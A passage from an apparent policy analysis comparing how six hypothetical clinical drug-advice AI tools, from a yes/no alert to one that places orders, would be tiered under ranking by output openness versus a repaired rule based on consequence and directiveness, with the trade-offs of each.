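| A: yes or no | 6th | 4 | 2 | Past records with agreed answers |
| B: one drug | Tied 4th | 4 | 2 | Past records with a list of acceptable drugs for each |
| C: three drugs, ranked | 3rd | 4 | 2 | As for B, plus a check on whether doctors simply take the top drug |
| D: free-text plan | 2nd | 4 | 2 | Expert grading, a search for dangerous errors and review of some plans after sale |
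| E: open conversation | 1st | 4 | 2 | As for D, but over long conversations with real users, and with more review after sale |
| F: places the order | Tied 4th | 5 | 3 | As for B, plus regular audits of its orders |

The two rankings differ most on version F. Ranking by openness puts it level with B, near the bottom, but the repaired rule puts it at the top because nobody approves the order. The repaired rule also moves version A up, from last place to the same tier as the open conversation.

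Some of these placements are debatable. Version C might belong in tier 3 if doctors weigh all three drugs, but radiologists in the experiment tended to follow the top diagnosis on a list, which is a reason for caution. Versions D and E are in tier 4 because either could name a single drug and tell the doctor to start it. If the maker of E could show that it only summarizes records and guidelines, even when pressed to do more, E would drop to tier 3, below the yes/no alert.

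A critic could object, with some truth, that openness still raises the tier under another name, since testing and monitoring are part of what a tier requires. The maker of version E would probably spend far more on evidence than the maker of version A, although both are in tier 4. But the extra duties would address the difficulty that free text creates, whereas moving E to tier 5 could also bring unrelated duties, such as those meant for products that act on their own. A maker could also reduce the extra work by making its product's answers easier to grade, which would be a real improvement.

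A more serious weakness is that the rule, like the IMDRF grid, gives one step of consequence the same weight as one step of directiveness, and no data support that choice. It puts a tool that automatically orders athlete's foot cream in the same tier as one that only informs doctors about sepsis, a placement many clinicians would reject. A regulator could use a table of agreed placements instead of adding up steps, but the table would take longer to negotiate and be harder to apply to new products.

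The repaired rule also loses most of the simplicity that made ranking by openness attractive. An official could sort the six tools by openness in a few minutes by looking at their screens. To apply the repaired rule, the official would have to find out which patients each tool is for, how doctors respond to its advice, what permissions it has and what has changed since its last assessment, and makers could dispute the answers.

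The loss is greatest for general chatbots, because a tier based on openness could apply from the day of release. Under the repaired rule, the developer would first have to foresee the chatbot's uses, and a single severe use would set the minimum tier for the whole product unless the developer could reliably prevent it. Many general chatbots would probably still end up in a high tier, but only after a much longer investigation.
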